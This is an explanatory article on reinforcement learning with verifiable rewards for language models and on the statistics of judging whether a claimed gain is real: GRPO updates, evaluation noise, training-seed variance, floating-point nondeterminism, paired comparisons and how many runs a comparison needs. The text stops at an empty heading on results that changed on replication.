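# Seed variance, evaluation noise and spurious rewards: judging whether reinforcement learning improved a language model

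## How reasoning models are trained by reinforcement learning and scored

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model produces many answers to a question, the program marks each one right or wrong, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that answers like the right ones become more likely. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced a family of openly released models and their training recipe, but the idea is older. Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that updating a system according to whether its answer was correct is close to the textbook definition of reinforcement learning.

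RLVR became prominent in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 models. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that one of these models, R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on a 2024 mathematics competition during training. That 62-point rise is far too large to be luck. Many later papers have reported much smaller gains from a new algorithm or reward, often on tests with a few dozen questions. Such gains are hard to distinguish from luck in scoring or training, or from a flaw in the comparison.

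### Base, instruct and distilled models

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer $o$ to a question $q$ is therefore a product over its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(o \mid q) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$$

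Here $o_t$ is the token at position $t$, $o_{<t}$ is everything before it in the answer, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. In reinforcement learning, the distribution $\pi_\theta$ is called the policy. Each token is drawn at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next.

A base model has had only pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. It continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which completes a sentence about the American president in 2006 with the right name, then continues with governors, senators and scraps of web pages. An instruct model has been trained further to follow instructions, usually beginning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate given answers. A distilled model has been trained on the outputs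 of a stronger one. The extended preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes six distilled models, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on 800,000 examples. The smallest has 1.5 billion parameters and started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

The meaning of a higher score after training depends partly on the starting model. A base model may fail a question only because it doesn't give a final answer in the format the checker requires, and training can fix that without changing the model's mathematical ability.

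### One training step

In each step of R1-Zero's training, Guo and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of 512 rollouts. A rollout is one sampled answer together with the reasoning that leads up to it. They scored mathematics answers with a rule that compared the final answer with the known solution, and programming answers with a compiler and a set of test cases. Answers received a separate format reward if the reasoning was between the required tags.

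The algorithm then has to turn these marks into changes to the model. Most open work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a cheaper version of an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it and uses the average reward of the other attempts at the same question as the point of comparison. If a question has $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

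$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage makes every token of that rollout more probable, a negative one makes every token less probable, and the size of the number sets the strength of the push.

Take a group of eight answers, two of them correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct answer gets an advantage of $0.75 / 0.433 \approx +1.73$ and each wrong answer gets $-0.25 / 0.433 \approx -0.58$. The two correct answers together weigh exactly as much as the six wrong ones, so the advantages sum to zero. (Code that computes the standard deviation with $G - 1$ in place of $G$, the default in the PyTorch library, gives +1.62 and −0.54.)

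If all eight answers are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group's rewards contribute nothing to the update. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, put the share of such groups at 44% for groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates. They also proved that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the update from one question equals the standard deviation of its rewards multiplied by the difference between the average direction that makes the correct answers more likely and the average direction that makes the wrong ones more likely. The standard deviation is largest when the group is evenly split, so those groups get the most weight.

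The advantages enter an objective that training tries to maximise:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{J_1 + \cdots + J_G}{G}\right], \qquad J_i = \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big)$$

The symbols have the following meanings.

- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions and over the groups of answers sampled for them.
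- $J_i$ is the contribution of the $i$-th rollout, $o_i$, and $T_i$ is the length of that rollout in tokens.
- $\rho_{i,t} = \pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t}) \,/\, \pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})$ is the probability of token $t$ under the model now, divided by its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, the version of the model that produced the rollouts.
- The clip function returns $\rho_{i,t}$ unchanged inside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ and returns the nearer limit outside it.
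- $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model has moved from a fixed reference copy, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving.

Clipping limits how far one batch of rollouts can change a token's probability. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and a token in a correct answer had a probability of 0.50 when the model produced it. Raising that probability improves the objective until the probability reaches 0.60, where the reward term becomes flat. If the same token were in a wrong answer, lowering its probability would stop improving the objective at 0.40. Before the first update on a batch, the current and old models are identical and every ratio is 1, so, as Lambert notes, clipping has no effect in a run that makes only one update per batch. *Tulu 3* used four updates per batch for its smaller models and one for its largest.

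The update called "GRPO" varies between papers. Guo and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 10 in one stage of R1's training, so a token's probability could grow elevenfold before clipping applied. A variant called Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so the group of eight above would get advantages of +0.75 and −0.25. Another variant, DAPO, discards the unanimous groups and samples more questions to replace them. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) omits both the division by length and the $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ penalty from the objective. These details can matter a good deal, since one explanation of why some models improve under random rewards depends on clipping.

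### How a finished model is scored

The usual measure is pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is right. Nobody can observe that chance directly, so researchers estimate it by sampling $k$ answers to each question and averaging. For a test of $n$ questions,

$$\text{avg@}k = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{i=1}^{k} c_{j,i}$$

where $c_{j,i}$ is 1 if the $i$-th answer to question $j$ is correct and 0 if not. Papers often print the result under the heading pass@1 whatever the value of $k$. It differs from pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is right, and from majority voting, which counts only the most frequent answer. Voting took R1-Zero from 77.9% to 86.7% on the same competition, with no change to the model.

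Three mathematics tests recur in this literature. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has 30 questions a year with whole-number answers, and researchers treat each year's set as a separate benchmark (AIME'24, AIME'25). AMC'23 is a set of 40 questions from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, the stage before the AIME. MATH-500 has 500 problems, at five levels of difficulty, from a larger collection called MATH. In a single pass through the test, one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points on AIME, 2.5 on AMC'23 and 0.2 on MATH-500. A larger $k$ makes the score steadier but does not add questions.

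The score also depends on settings unrelated to training. Temperature controls how randomly tokens are drawn. At 0 the software always takes the most probable token, and higher values make unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn. Top-p restricts each draw to the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p. DeepSeek's researchers avoided temperature 0 because it made long answers repetitive and gave scores that varied widely between successive versions of a model. They used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, with 64 answers per question on AIME and 16 on MATH-500.

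The token limit cuts off longer answers, which then usually count as wrong. The prompt template is the wording and formatting around the question. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* that instruct models lose accuracy without their own template, while base models such as Qwen2.5-Math may do better with none. In answer extraction, a program finds the final answer in the text, often inside a box requested in the prompt, and compares it with the solution. A checker that accepts only an identical string will reject 0.5 where the solution has 1/2, so a model can gain points by learning the expected notation.

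Published evaluations differ on nearly all of these points. Hochlehnert and colleagues collected the settings that developers had used for AIME'24, and five of the models they list show the spread:

| Model | Starting model | Temperature | Token limit | Answers per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.6 | 32,768 | 64 |
| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.4 | 3,072 | 4 |
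| Oat-Zero-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0 | 3,000 | 1 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 0.6 | 32,768 | 16 |
| STILL-3-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 0.6 | 32,768 | 5 |

Some of the variation has a reason. Hochlehnert and colleagues themselves capped the models built directly on Qwen2.5-Math at 4,096 tokens. But the published scores of the first three models reflect differences in test conditions as well as training methods.

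### Three ways a reported gain can mislead

Evaluation noise is the variation in a fixed model's score across repeated evaluations. It comes mainly from the random draws, which the evaluation seed fixes. This seed is the number that starts the random-number generator when a finished model is tested.

Training variance is the variation in true ability among models trained with the same recipe but different seeds. The training seed fixes the order of the questions, the sampling of rollouts and any random initial weights. The worked group shows how differences start. A model that solves a question one time in four produces exactly two correct answers in eight only about 31% of the time. About 21% of the time it produces three, which changes the advantages to +1.29 and −0.77, and about 10% of the time it produces none and learns nothing from the question. Runs with different seeds therefore draw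 their next rollouts from slightly different models, and over hundreds of steps they can diverge. Researchers knew of this problem well before RLVR. Hochlehnert and colleagues cite Henderson and colleagues, who raised concerns about reproducibility in reinforcement learning in 2018, and several studies of how strongly reinforcement learning results depend on the random seed, including one by Agarwal and colleagues from 2021.

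Systematic error pushes a comparison in the same direction every time. The baseline (the model or method that a claimed improvement is measured against) may have had a bad template or too small a token limit. The training or scoring code may contain a bug. Or the benchmark's questions may have been in the model's training data, which is called contamination.

A simple formula separates the three. Suppose a team trains a recipe $m$ times with independent seeds and puts each finished model through the whole test $k$ times. The expected squared error of the average score is

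$$\frac{\tau^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2}{mk} + b^2$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of true ability between training runs, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single scoring, and $b$ is the systematic error. With illustrative values of 2 points for $\tau$ and 5 for $\sigma$, and no systematic error, one run scored once has a typical error of 5.4 points. Scoring that same model 64 times brings the error down to 2.1, and further scoring barely helps, because what remains is training variance. Four runs scored 64 times each bring it to about 1.0. No number of repetitions changes $b$. In a comparison of two methods a fault that costs both the same number of points cancels out, and one that affects only the baseline goes straight into the reported gain.

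Picking the best of several training runs can bias a comparison of methods, because the best of five runs of a new method will tend to beat a single run of an equally good old one. For teams building a model for release, however, Lambert advises running several seeds on their best settings, since a lucky run is useful if the model is truly better.

Each kind of systematic error needs its own check. Lambert treats a drop of 10 to 20 points on tests that post-training normally hardly changes, such as the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, as a sign of a badly broken training job, but smaller bugs don't cause such a drop. To reduce contamination, DeepSeek removed every training text that shared a ten-word sequence with a test question or its solution, including about six million texts in mathematics alone. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that this filter misses paraphrases and that benchmarks released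 before 2024 may still be contaminated. MATH-500 draws on problems published in 2021. Chen and colleagues recount that Qwen-Math models made striking gains on this test when a coin toss decided the rewards.

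## Scoring the same model many times

In the error formula above, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single scoring. It depends on the number of questions in the test and the model's chance of solving each one, so researchers can estimate it before they run anything. The same calculation also accounts for the luck in which questions the test contains, which the earlier formula left out.

### The variance of a benchmark score

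Suppose a model solves question $j$ with probability $p_j$. One sampled answer scores 1 with that probability and 0 otherwise, so its variance is $p_j(1-p_j)$. This is 0.25 for a question the model solves half the time, and zero for a question it always or never solves. The average of $k$ independent answers has a variance $k$ times smaller. Averaging over the $n$ questions of a fixed test then gives

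$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score on these questions}) = \frac{1}{nk}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} p_j(1-p_j)$$

This is evaluation noise, and with $k=1$ its square root is $\sigma$. It comes mostly from questions of medium difficulty. *AgentLens* (2026), which describes a benchmark for coding agents, reports five runs of one model on 32 test items. Fifteen items passed every time and one failed every time, so all the variation in the pass rate came from the other 16.

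A test is also a selection. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool, because developers usually care about a skill and not about 30 particular items. Another draw could have been easier or harder. The solve probabilities of $n$ drawn questions have an average whose variance is $\mathrm{Var}(p)/n$, where $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ measures how much the questions in the pool differ in difficulty for this model. The two sources add up:

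$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{avg@}k) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{n} + \frac{\mathrm{E}[p(1-p)]}{nk}$$

Here $\mathrm{E}$ is the average over the pool. The right-hand term comes from randomness in the sampled answers and shrinks as $k$ grows. The left-hand term comes from which questions happened to be drawn, so it shrinks only with more questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the right-hand term prediction noise and the left-hand term data noise.

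Both can be large on AIME. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model averaged 28.7% on AIME'24 when Hochlehnert's team tested it. If all 30 questions were equally hard for the model, the standard deviation of one run would be $\sqrt{0.287 \times 0.713/30}$, or 8.3 points. The standard deviation measured over ten runs was only 4.8 points, because the questions are not equally hard. A model that always solved nine questions and never solved the other 21 would score 30% on every run, with no evaluation noise.

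The rest of the variance comes from the choice of questions. Because $\mathrm{E}[p(1-p)] = \bar p(1-\bar p) - \mathrm{Var}(p)$, where $\bar p$ is the average accuracy, the total standard error with one answer per question is 8.3 points however it splits between the two sources. Sampled answers contribute 4.8 points, so the choice of questions must contribute about 6.7 ($4.8^2 + 6.7^2 \approx 8.3^2$). Sampling 64 answers per question would cut the 4.8 to 0.6 but leave the 6.7 unchanged. Nobody draws AIME questions at random, so treating them as a sample from a larger pool is an idealisation. Still, 28.7% is a much less precise measure of mathematical ability than a team's repeated runs suggest.

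Treating those 64 passes as 1,920 separate questions would give a standard error of 1.0 point, which is too large for the evaluation noise (0.6) and far too small for the total (6.7). The same problem arises when questions are related. Miller found that the correct standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, was about three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent. The usual remedy is to treat each group of related results as one unit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this by resampling whole questions rather than their individual paraphrases. It also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

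### What repeated scoring found

Hochlehnert and colleagues measured evaluation noise by scoring nine models on AIME'24, AMC'23 and MATH-500 with 20 evaluation seeds each. The models had 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, and they included two of DeepSeek's distilled models and several that other teams had trained further from the smaller of the two. For each model, they varied only the seed and kept the hardware, software, temperature (0.8), top-p (0.9) and token limit (32,768) fixed.

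The paper's text gives a standard deviation across seeds of 5 to 15 points, but sampling alone cannot produce a standard deviation of 15. On 30 questions, the standard deviation from sampling is at most $\sqrt{0.25/30}$, or 9.1 points, and it reaches that only if the model solves every question exactly half the time. The paper's results table, which uses ten seeds per model on AIME, also shows lower values. Across its 33 models, the median on AIME'24 is 3.9 points, nine models have 5 or more, and the highest value is 8.9. The figure of 15 more likely describes the gap between the best and worst of 20 runs. For normally distributed scores, that gap averages about 3.7 standard deviations, or about 15 points when the standard deviation is 4.

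The ceiling also helps find faults. One small model in the table averages 12.0% on MATH-500 with a standard deviation of 6.5 points over three seeds, but at that accuracy on 500 questions, sampling alone should produce a standard deviation of at most 1.5 points. Some other difference between the runs almost certainly caused the rest.

Hochlehnert and colleagues resampled averages of one to ten runs on AIME'24 to find out how many runs are enough. They found averages of one or two runs very unstable and averages of ten much steadier, so they recommend at least ten seeds on small tests. By the formula, ten runs reduce the standard error from 4.8 points to 1.5 for one model, and to 2.1 for the difference between two such models. A gap must exceed about 4 points before luck in the sampled answers becomes an unlikely explanation. Ten seeds are therefore a sensible minimum, but too few to confirm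 a claimed gain of 2 or 3 points on AIME.

A standard deviation calculated from ten totals is uncertain. The 4.8 above has a 95% interval of roughly 3.3 to 8.8. Wang recommends computing the variance separately for each question and then averaging, which gives a more precise estimate from the same answers. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, estimates from the usual method, which takes the variance of the five totals, had about 500 times the variance of the per-question estimates.

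Scoring settings also changed the averages. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that varying temperature from 0 to 1 changed a single model's accuracy by up to 15 points, and varying top-p changed it by up to 8. Higher temperatures raised peak accuracy but made scores less stable, while higher top-p values generally raised accuracy without making scores less stable. Low token limits lowered accuracy, and a mathematics prompt inside the model's own chat template worked best. The team advises tuning temperature and top-p for each model and then fixing them across tests, which is fair only if the baseline gets as much tuning as the new model.

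Some of the reported differences may be due to chance. With three seeds each, one 7-billion-parameter model scored 22.2% on AIME'24 in one evaluation package and 17.7% in another, while a second model scored 26.6% in both. The first model's standard deviation in the results table is 3.2 points, so a 4.5-point gap between two three-seed averages is only about 1.7 standard errors. Scores also differed across five compute clusters, by up to 8 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 6 for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model. Five ten-seed averages of that larger model would differ by about 4.6 points from best to worst by chance alone. The cluster results are good evidence that a seed doesn't reproduce the same answers on another machine, but weaker evidence that the choice of machine systematically raises or lowers a model's score.

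Newer measurements agree fairly well with the formula, which predicts a standard deviation of $4.8/\sqrt{32}$, or 0.85 points, for 32 answers per question on AIME'24. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026) scored fixed checkpoints (saved copies of a model) three times each at avg@32 and found standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.2 points on AIME'24 and 0.2 to 0.8 on an 83-question version of AMC'23. They treat differences of a point or less on a 30-question test as noise.

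*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of openly released models, covers more tests. The developers ran 14 models three times on each test and averaged the standard deviations across models. The average was largest on the science test GPQA, at 1.48 points, followed by 1.24 on the chat test AlpacaEval and 0.88 on the instruction-following test IFEval. It was 0.54 on AIME'24 at avg@32, 0.25 on MATH and 0.22 on MMLU. An individual model can be noisier than these averages, and a standard deviation estimated from three runs tends to be about a tenth too low.

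More precise scores take more computing time. During development of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, evaluation used 10 to 20% of the computing budget. Lambert recounts that LiveCodeBench, a programming test, was noisy but took little computing because it has few questions, and that running it ten times per model made it one of the stable tests. Doing the same for every test would quickly require much more computing.

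A smaller $k$ can leave a lot of noise. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) reports that the avg@8 scores of fixed checkpoints have standard deviations of 0.5 to 1.3 points for its 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, and 4.2 to 5.6 points for its 4-billion-parameter model. At the same training step, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 66.2% with the new method and 59.0% with the baseline. If the two scorings are independent, the standard deviation of their difference is about 7.8 points, which is larger than the 7.2-point gain.

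The same problem affects systems that wrap a model in a prompting or search procedure. Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonBENCH*, ran 30 trials of each configuration across ten such procedures, 12 models and six tasks. On HotpotQA, a question-answering test, the top procedure beat its nearest competitor in 77% of head-to-head runs, so comparing one run of each would have ranked them wrongly almost a quarter of the time. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a 77% win rate means that the true gap is about one standard deviation of a single run. The top model beat its nearest competitor in 88% of head-to-head runs.

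Potatmitis and colleagues also divided the variance of individual results among possible causes. The task, the system, the question and their combinations accounted for about three quarters of it. Shifts common to a whole run explained only 1.2% across procedures and 0.6% across models, and about a quarter remained unexplained. Independent luck on each question would produce this pattern, because it does not push a whole run's results in the same direction and is therefore counted as unexplained variance.

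### Why identical settings give different answers

Scoring at temperature 0, known as greedy decoding, involves no random draws. Potatmitis and colleagues still found that the middle half of their runs' scores was spread about as widely at temperature 0 as at 0.7, and in some cases more widely. They conclude that the random drawing of tokens is not the main source of the variation. That conclusion needs some care, because greedy decoding can still produce different tokens on different runs.

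The reason is that computers store a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of addition can change the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models. Just above 1, the values that BF16 can store are about 0.0078 apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then rounds down to 1 again. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same result for these numbers.

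A language model performs a huge number of such additions for each token. Usually the rounding makes no difference, but it can change which token leads when two are almost equally probable. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. After such a switch, the model continues from a different text, and a reasoning model may write thousands of further tokens before it answers. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes the same mechanism.

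Yuan and colleagues measured the effect with greedy decoding under 12 configurations: two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 questions. For DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model on AIME'24, accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 points in BF16, 5.74 in FP16 (a 16-bit format with finer rounding) and zero in FP32. In BF16, the length of its answers to the same question had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. The accuracy of two instruct models, which write much shorter answers, varied by less than 2 points in BF16. On MATH-500, the distilled model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only about 1 point, as expected from a test with 500 questions.

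So this model's scores were no steadier with greedy decoding in BF16 than with ordinary sampling, which had a standard deviation of 6.3 points over ten seeds in tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues. Twelve configurations are too few to conclude that greedy decoding is less steady.

The order of addition can change even on one machine. Willison (2025) summarises work by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, which attributes this mainly to the number of requests that a server handles together, which changes with the load. The lab rejects the common explanation that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, because the usual computation seldom contains an operation whose result depends on that order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the low-level programs (kernels) may give identical results for an identical batch and still add in a different order when the batch size changes.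 The result of a request can therefore depend on the other requests that arrive at the same moment. Splitting a model across several GPUs (tensor parallelism) also changes the order, and Lambert lists both batch size and tensor parallelism among the sources of variance in Olmo's evaluations.

Engineers can remove these differences, but the model then runs somewhat more slowly. A batch-invariant kernel gives a request the same result whatever else is in the batch. Yuan and colleagues' method stores the model in 16-bit precision and computes in 32-bit. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes kernels whose order of addition depends only on the dimensions of the calculation, so different types of GPU carry out the same sequence of operations.

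Exact repeatability lets one team check another's score and makes bugs easier to trace. It doesn't make the score more accurate, because a fixed seed on a deterministic system returns the same lucky or unlucky run every time. Using the same seed for two models doesn't remove luck from the comparison either. As Wang notes, a fixed seed works only for exactly the same model, and any training changes the model. Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling with several runs where the budget allows, and using FP32 when reporting a single greedy run.

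Lowering the temperature can also shift noise from the sampling of answers to the choice of questions, where scoring the model repeatedly doesn't reduce it. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test on which a model's chance of being right, $p$, varies evenly between 0 and 1 from question to question. At temperature 0, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0. The evaluation noise disappears, but the variance between questions, $\mathrm{Var}(p)$, rises from 1/12 to 1/4. Wang observed the same trade-off on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the noise came from the choice of questions at temperature 0.2 and from the sampling of answers at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

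### Comparing two models question by question

Most claims about a training method concern a difference between two models and not the score of one. If both models answer the same questions, much of the question luck cancels out. A hard set lowers both scores. Comparing only the two averages throws this information away, whereas a paired comparison takes the difference on each question first. With $d_j$ for the difference between the solve probabilities of models A and B on question $j$, the squared standard error of the average difference is

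$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(d) + \frac{\mathrm{E}[p_A(1-p_A)]}{k_A} + \frac{\mathrm{E}[p_B(1-p_B)]}{k_B}\right)$$

Suppose training raised the chance of success by exactly 5 points on every question. Then $\mathrm{Var}(d)$ would be zero and question luck would vanish from the comparison, however much the questions differed in difficulty. The noise from sampled answers would remain, because the two models draw their answers independently. Pairing therefore works best together with repeated sampling. Wang shows this for HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, for typical pairs of models at about 50% accuracy:

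| Method of comparison | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate averages, one answer per question | 6 points | 11 points |
| Two separate averages, many answers per question | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, many answers per question | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

The column heading uses the conventional threshold: if the models were equally good, a difference this large would appear less than 5% of the time. Wang also found a rule of thumb that held across most tests. With one answer per question, the standard error of a paired difference is about $\sqrt{\bar p(1-\bar p)/n}$, the same as the standard error of one model's score. On AIME at 28.7% accuracy that is 8.3 points, so a difference would have to reach about 16 points, or five questions, to pass the threshold. (The threshold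 itself is approximate on so short a test, since the bell-curve calculation behind it needs about 100 questions.)

Pairing helps most when the models being compared share a starting point, as they usually do in reinforcement learning. Wang compared two training runs from one checkpoint on the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified. One curve lay above the other at every step, but this does not rule out question luck, because every point on both curves comes from the same 500 tasks. When Wang resampled the tasks and treated the runs as unpaired, the weaker run often came out ahead. With pairing, the difference was 1.7 standard errors. Also averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5, well above the usual threshold of 1.96.

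Scoring the same questions repeatedly cannot replace this analysis. Wang describes two deterministic models that answer 100 true-or-false questions, one getting 50 right and the other 52. Repeating the test always gives the same gap of two. But each count would vary by about five from one set of 100 questions to the next, so the second model may well be no better. Repetition alone is enough only when the goal is to compare the models on those exact questions.

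*evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that reads the output of common evaluation packages and runs paired comparisons with grouped errors, using decades-old statistical methods. To use these methods, researchers mainly need to keep and publish the result for each question, because nobody can recover the pairing from two averages.

Miller also calculates that a test needs about 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference 80% of the time, assuming no evaluation noise and a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results. With 198 questions, the smallest difference it can detect at that rate is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. The results of a model and its trained successor are often much more strongly correlated than 0.5, so a smaller test is sometimes enough.

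Gkountouras and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 83 AMC questions without using the correct answers, then compared it with the untrained model on AIME'24 at avg@32. They used a bootstrap, resampling the questions 10,000 times and recalculating the paired difference each time. The gain was 7.0 points, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 11.0. Its standard error was about 2 points, while the variance formula gives roughly 10 for the difference between two separate averages at these accuracies.

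On AIME'25 the same pair differed by 2.5 points, with an interval from −1.9 to +6.8. Repeated scorings of fixed checkpoints on AIME'24 had varied by only about a point, so most of this interval's width comes from which questions were on the test, and scoring the two models again would hardly narrow it. Combining the 60 questions from both years did narrow it, giving a gain of 4.7 points with an interval from 2.0 to 7.7. However, the bootstrap keeps both checkpoints fixed, so none of these intervals includes the variation from training the model again.

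## Training the same recipe many times

A claim about a training method applies to all the models that people might train with it, so testing the claim requires several training runs per recipe.

### What a training seed changes

The training seed determines the order of the questions and the sampling of rollouts. It can also determine some initial weights, as in low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains small added matrices, some of which start from random values.

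Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek, then repeated the training twice, changing only the seed. They used supervised fine-tuning with LoRA, which involves no rollouts, so the seed affected only the initial LoRA matrices and the order of the data. With greedy decoding on the same 1,000 questions, the three models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%.

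If the team had trained only the second model, scoring it again would have given about 68.7% every time, and only another training run could have shown that the same recipe could reach 76%. A team choosing between two finished models can ignore the luck of each training run, since its effect is a real part of each model's ability, but that luck is a source of error in a comparison of methods.

Fixing the seed does not make training repeatable either. The rounding differences that change a model's answers during scoring also occur during training, where they can change a rollout and therefore every later update. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) trained a computer-use agent, a model that operates software by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. When they retrained it with the same settings, the rate at which it made the correct click went from 0.05 to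 0.86.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the final score among runs of one recipe. It includes training variance and the evaluation noise that remains after scoring each model $k$ times, so $s^2 = \tau^2 + \sigma^2/k$ in the earlier notation. If a team trains each of two recipes $n$ times, the standard error of the difference between their average scores is $s\sqrt{2/n}$.

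An observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to pass the usual 5% threshold. For this to happen 80% of the time (a power of 80%), the true gain $\Delta$ must be another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold. Setting $\Delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\,s\sqrt{2/n}$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2 s^2}{\Delta^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{s^2}{\Delta^2}$$

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) applies this formula with a standard deviation of 5 points, the value for a series of experiments on one or a few GPUs. The table also includes two smaller standard deviations for comparison.

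| True gain | Runs per recipe, $s$ = 5 points | $s$ = 2.5 points | $s$ = 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 points | 44 | 11 | 2 |
| 2 points | 99 | 25 | 4 |
| 1 point | 393 | 99 | 16 |

Halving the gain or doubling the standard deviation quadruples the number of runs needed. For 90% power, the constant 15.7 rises to about 21.

The smallest numbers in the table are too low, because the formula assumes $s$ is known. A team with four runs per recipe has to estimate $s$ from those same runs, and the appropriate t-test then detects a gain of two standard deviations only about 65% of the time. The detection rate rises to about 79% with five runs per recipe and 88% with six. A single run per recipe gives no estimate of $s$.

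Comparing a trained model with the model that training started from takes fewer runs. The starting model is fixed, so only the trained model varies between runs, and the formula gives $7.85\,s^2/\Delta^2$ runs in total.

Before adding runs, a team should find out how much of $s$ comes from sampling and how much from differences between training runs. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model had a standard deviation of 4.8 points on AIME'24 from sampling alone. If a recipe for such a model showed an $s$ of 5 points with one scoring per run, the standard deviation from training would be only about 1.4 points ($1.4^2 + 4.8^2 \approx 5^2$). Scoring each model 32 times and averaging the results would reduce $s$ to about 1.6 points, and the runs needed to detect a 2-point gain would fall from 99 to 11.

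The training setup also affects $s$. In one of Verma's comparisons, models trained with 4-bit quantisation (storing the weights with very few digits) had about a third of the standard deviation of models trained in BF16, so the same claim needed six or seven runs instead of 56. Less variation did not mean equal quality, however. Verma had earlier concluded from a single seed that 4-bit training matched BF16, but retracted this after applying the formula to past results.

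### Results that changed on replication

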